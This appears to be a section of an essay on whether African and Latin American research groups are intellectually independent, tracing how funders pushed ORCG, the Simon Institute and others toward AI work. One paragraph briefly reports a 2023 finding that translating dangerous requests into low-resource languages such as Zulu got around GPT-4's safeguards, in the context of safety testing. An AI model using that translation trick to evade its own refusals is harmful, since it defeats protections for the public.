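African researchers disagree about how much attention extreme AI risk deserves. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that international efforts increasingly measure one category of risk and overlook others. She works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, which Abungu co-wrote, warns that advanced AI could cause devastation or even human extinction long before Africans see its promised benefits.

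In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about existential risk did not make people worry less about immediate harms. This only partly answers Orembo, because a ministry with three AI specialists still has to decide what they work on. The worry that existential risk distracts from immediate harms is therefore more reasonable in Nairobi than in London. But if a ministry waits for clear evidence of extreme danger, other countries may already have written the rules by then.

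Most governments have taken neither side. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African AI policies, finds that all of them put development first. Their safety provisions are comparatively shallow and mostly about near-term harms, but probably still exceed what the countries' institutions can carry out. Orembo and Abungu would both want stronger regulators.

They could also agree on testing AI in African languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that translating dangerous requests into languages such as Zulu often got around GPT-4's safeguards. A team testing medical chatbots in Zulu could use the same translators to check whether a model would help build a weapon. After the tests, a government with money for only one investigation would face a harder choice between a chatbot that is misdiagnosing patients now and a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

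## Who pays, and who sets the priorities

Donors often decide what research groups with small budgets work on. Several organizations outside Britain and the United States began with a broad list of global dangers and now work mostly on AI. Their staff may have concluded that AI was the greatest danger, or found that donors would pay for nothing else.

### What intellectual independence means

A group is intellectually independent if it chooses its questions and reaches its conclusions for its own reasons, and could continue to do so if its funders disagreed. A team in Bogotá, Geneva or Berkeley can follow or ignore the agenda of a foundation in California, so location doesn't show whether a group is independent. Agreeing with a funder doesn't prove that a group is dependent, since people can reach the same view as their funder by reading the same evidence.

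Suppose a Californian foundation pays 90% of the costs of an institute in Bogotá that studies volcanic winters, then offers to pay only for work on AI. If the staff refuse and the institute shrinks, they have shown their independence. If they accept, an outsider cannot easily tell whether they did so because of the evidence or to keep their salaries.

Financial records give some clues about how much funders shape a group's priorities. One is the share of its income that comes from British and American funders, although a grant for general support leaves more freedom than a grant for a named project. A change of mission soon after a grant may also reflect the funder's influence. The best evidence is probably a project that staff publicly say they want to do but then drop for lack of money, since their own view of its value has not changed.

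Influence can come from expertise as well as money. The Global Challenges Foundation had its founder's fortune and did not need British or American donors, but it relied on researchers in Oxford for its 2016 report.

### ORCG's money

In the summer of 2023, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, as ORCG was then called, announced that its major fundraising efforts had failed and that only gifts from private individuals were keeping it open. Without $87,000 to cover the six months from October, it expected to suspend operations at the end of September. Donors then gave $95,000, apparently without restricting it to a particular subject. ORCG planned to spend the next six months on the EU's AI negotiations, its contacts in Argentina and a report on risk management in Latin America.

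Larger grants followed, but they were for work on AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, supported ORCG's work on the EU's code of practice, according to ORCG's review of 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended $110,000 for AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. In October 2024 it recommended another $212,510 over two years for the AI Risk Explorer website, according to Good Ventures. The website grant was worth about $106,000 a year, roughly 60% of what the whole organization had needed to keep running in 2023.

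The next month, JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas (2024), in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*, asked donors to fund work on risks other than AI. They welcomed the boom in funding for AI safety but warned that it could overshadow other dangers. They listed six projects on pandemics, food and risk management, which would cost $280,000 to $435,000 in total. They thought most of their plans in these areas would very likely not go ahead in 2025 without new money. ALLFED published its own appeal a few hours later, according to the EA Forum's *JuanGarcia* page. Juan García worked for both organizations, so he was asking the same community to support two food programs on the same day.

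ORCG had not yet given up subjects other than AI. Of the 13 publications that JorgeTorresC and colleagues listed for 2024, six were about AI, four about pandemics, two about food and one about risk management in general.

ORCG's position had worsened by 30 April 2025, when it asked for at least $55,000 within a month to find out whether funders wanted its non-AI work enough for it to continue. It now listed three projects: help for OECD delegations, the food campaign in Brazil and a biosecurity workshop in Mexico costing $38,000 to $78,000. The $55,000 would have covered the cheapest version of the Brazilian campaign or of the workshop, but not both, and it was too little for the OECD work.

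Four of the six projects from November were no longer on the list. One was a $55,000 to $85,000 exercise in which Argentine officials would have practiced responding to a loss of sunlight. If ORCG dropped it for lack of money, the timing was unfortunate, because Argentina's government was then revising the national plan from which the sunlight chapter disappeared.

ORCG also gave donors a new reason to fund work on food and biosecurity. It argued that rapid AI progress could worsen tensions between countries, undermine nuclear deterrence and speed up the design of biological weapons. The argument is reasonable, but it is also the one most likely to appeal to donors who care mainly about AI, so those donors may have influenced how ORCG presented its work.

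ORCG does not seem to have announced whether it raised the $55,000. The appeal received no comments, and in August 2026 it was still the latest post on the EA Forum page of Roberto Tinoco, an ORCG staff member. The organization has apparently survived, since in 2026 Guillem Bas's EA Forum page still listed him as its AI policy lead and García's Manifund profile still listed him as its director. But Bas works on AI and García also has a job at ALLFED, so neither profile is evidence that ORCG's food and pandemic programs continued.

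The $55,000 was tiny by the standards of the field's donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth $34.33 million, mostly for AI, or more than 600 times as much. ORCG is not on the list, though it may not have applied. The fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who helped found Cambridge's existential-risk center, but at least half of the six evaluators who guide grants in its main track work at American or British institutions. Two lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, and a third works at Cambridge.

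### The Simon Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory

The Simon Institute's first year illustrates how a small funder can have a large influence. It sent six proposals worth about $600,000 to EA Funds, a set of grant programs run by effective altruists, and received $46,000, about 29% of its first-year income of $156,000. Private donors gave another CHF 68,000, and if all of them were effective altruists, the movement's share was closer to 77%.

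The funders' conditions mattered more than the percentage. The institute agreed not to seek any other grant above CHF 100,000 until March 2022, so that it would stay aligned with funders who shared its values. The funders understandably worried that an inexperienced organization with ambitious public plans might do harm and be hard to close, but the limit also made it harder for the institute to reduce its dependence on them. It did sign a CHF 50,000 agreement with the Swiss government to study the governance of existential risk in general, but seeking a government grant above CHF 100,000 would have broken its promise.

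The institute grew quickly after the restriction ended. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's page on the institute. It was still working on existential risk as a whole at the time, so the core's donors did not always require a focus on AI.

Then, in November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, which ended the Future Fund, a major donor to the institute. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute narrowed its work to AI the following year. Given the timing, either the lost funding or the major advance in AI could explain the change. The EA Forum's page gives only one reason, that the institute recognized AI as one of the most consequential technologies of the time.

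The institute has also received $1,461,194 over two years in general support. Open Philanthropy described it as a think tank on global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, describes it as a think tank on frontier AI. Both file the grant under AI. That label is weak evidence of what a group does, since Open Philanthropy also filed $2,320,000 for Global Shield under AI, although the grant was for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. Still, staff who know which budget their salaries come from have a reason to keep its managers satisfied.

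The Existential Risk Observatory is a better test because its founders paid its costs at first, when they were already trying to get AI into the newspapers. It later reported that it had found outside funding and encouraged others to try (Existential Risk Observatory, 2022). By November 2024 it worked only on AI. Its supporters had included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, but Barten wrote that the amounts were modest and that the organization had enough money for about five months.

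The Observatory's founders were already interested in AI when they were spending their own money, so that interest cannot have come from donors. Donors may have influenced its decision to stop working on other risks. In his appeal, Barten offered donors the chance to fund a paper on an AI treaty for $18,000, and the Observatory published such a paper the next year.

### Groups with other money

The table compares these organizations with others that have different funders or kept different priorities. It relies on grant records and the groups' own descriptions. Calculating each funder's share of a group's income would require full accounts.

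| Group | Known sources of money | Early priorities | Later priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCG | Private donors, then core funders for AI | AI, pandemics, food, risk management | AI secure, the rest in doubt |
| Simon Institute | Core funders, Swiss government, private donors | Existential risk in general | AI |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Founders, then mostly core funders | Existential risk in general | AI |
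| ILINA | Core funders | AI, biological risks, animal welfare | Mostly AI |
| ALLFED | Core funders and others | Food | Food |
| Boyd and Wilson | University post, consultancy, some core grants | Islands in pandemics | Islands in nuclear winter, trade and fuel |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Founder's fortune | Governance of many global risks | The same |
| Heidelberg center | German research ministry | How people imagine and survive the end of their world | The same |
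| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese government | Building AI | Building AI and studying its extreme risks |

Leaving aside the Shanghai laboratory, which started with AI, four of the six groups with core money narrowed toward AI, and neither of the two without it did. This is only weak support for the funding explanation because the numbers are so small. If funding made no difference and four of the eight groups narrowed at random, there would be about a one in five chance that neither group without core money was among them. The eight are also not a random sample. Heidelberg's center, for example, belongs to the humanities and would probably not have become an AI institute whoever paid for it.

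Boyd and Wilson are the most useful exception. They lost the FTX Future Fund as a donor when the Simon Institute did, but continued to study islands. They could probably afford to because each had another income. They had also spent years working on pandemics and food, so they would have had little to offer a laboratory in San Francisco.

ALLFED also kept working on its original subject, and its income from one major donor appears to have fallen. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it nearly $1.3 million by June 2022 but recommended only $30,000 in the 2025 round, less than the $40,000 it had already paid ALLFED as an advance. The same round recommended $400,000 for the Simon Institute, $369,000 for ILINA, $336,000 each for The Future Society and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and $311,000 for SaferAI.

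If donors reward AI work this strongly, a list of surviving groups will exaggerate how many people changed their minds, because a food organization that closed in 2024, for example, would not be in the table.

### Did money or AI progress cause the change?

If funding explains the turn to AI, groups that depend on British and American donors would narrow their work to AI, while groups with other funding would continue to cover a range of risks. The changes would follow the grants, and some staff would keep seeking money for the work they gave up. If AI progress changed people's minds, groups would turn to AI soon after visible advances, whoever funds them, and would lose interest in raising money for other risks.

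ORCG is the clearest case for the funding explanation. It planned to work on several dangers when donors did not restrict its money to AI, but could be sure of continuing only its AI work when they did. Its staff appealed for funding for the other programs in November 2024 and April 2025, well after ChatGPT's release, so AI progress had not persuaded them to abandon their work on food and pandemics.

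The Observatory's history is evidence against a purely financial explanation, but not strong evidence for the other explanation. Its founders took AI seriously before ChatGPT, so the arguments about AI must have first convinced them, rather than the recent advances. ILINA's history is harder to interpret. Its fellowship was already mostly about AI in 2025, so that year's large grant may have rewarded the change rather than caused it.

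Better evidence that progress changed minds comes from people the core's donors do not pay. Official Chinese guidance gave more space to loss of control in 2026. The Observatory's surveys also found a sharp rise in awareness of AI as an extinction risk among American respondents, whose incomes did not depend on their answers. Donors changed their views too. The European AI Fund's *Strategy 2023-2025* (2024) says that ChatGPT transformed the debate and that funders increasingly recognize AI's importance. The fund also worries about corporate power, so it isn't simply repeating the core's fear of extinction.

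The two explanations therefore overlap, because AI progress persuaded donors, who then changed what small groups could afford to do. A group's staff could be fully convinced that AI matters and still narrow their work further than they would have chosen. AI progress explains why organizations added AI to their lists better than it explains why ORCG might have had to drop everything else, since it did not make a volcanic winter any less likely.

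Small teams also have reasons besides funding to specialize. A dozen people cannot follow AI, pathogens and crop models equally well, and after 2023 diplomats in Geneva wanted help preparing for AI negotiations. The Simon Institute could have chosen to focus on AI even with a guaranteed income.

An individual donor in the core who declines to fund food research is not telling anyone what to think, and a donor with limited money who believes AI is the greatest danger should spend it on AI. But when a few donors with similar views supply most of the money, a group in Latin America can lose a program without any of them intending it, and its remaining work will then look like agreement with the core. In ORCG's case, people can distinguish lost funding from agreement only because it published its appeals, and most groups do not publish a list of the projects they could not afford.

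Yearly accounts would help show who sets the priorities, especially if they separated general support from grants for named projects. A direct test would be to give several of these groups two years of funding for work on any global catastrophe they chose, with no promise of renewal, and see how much of it they spent on AI.
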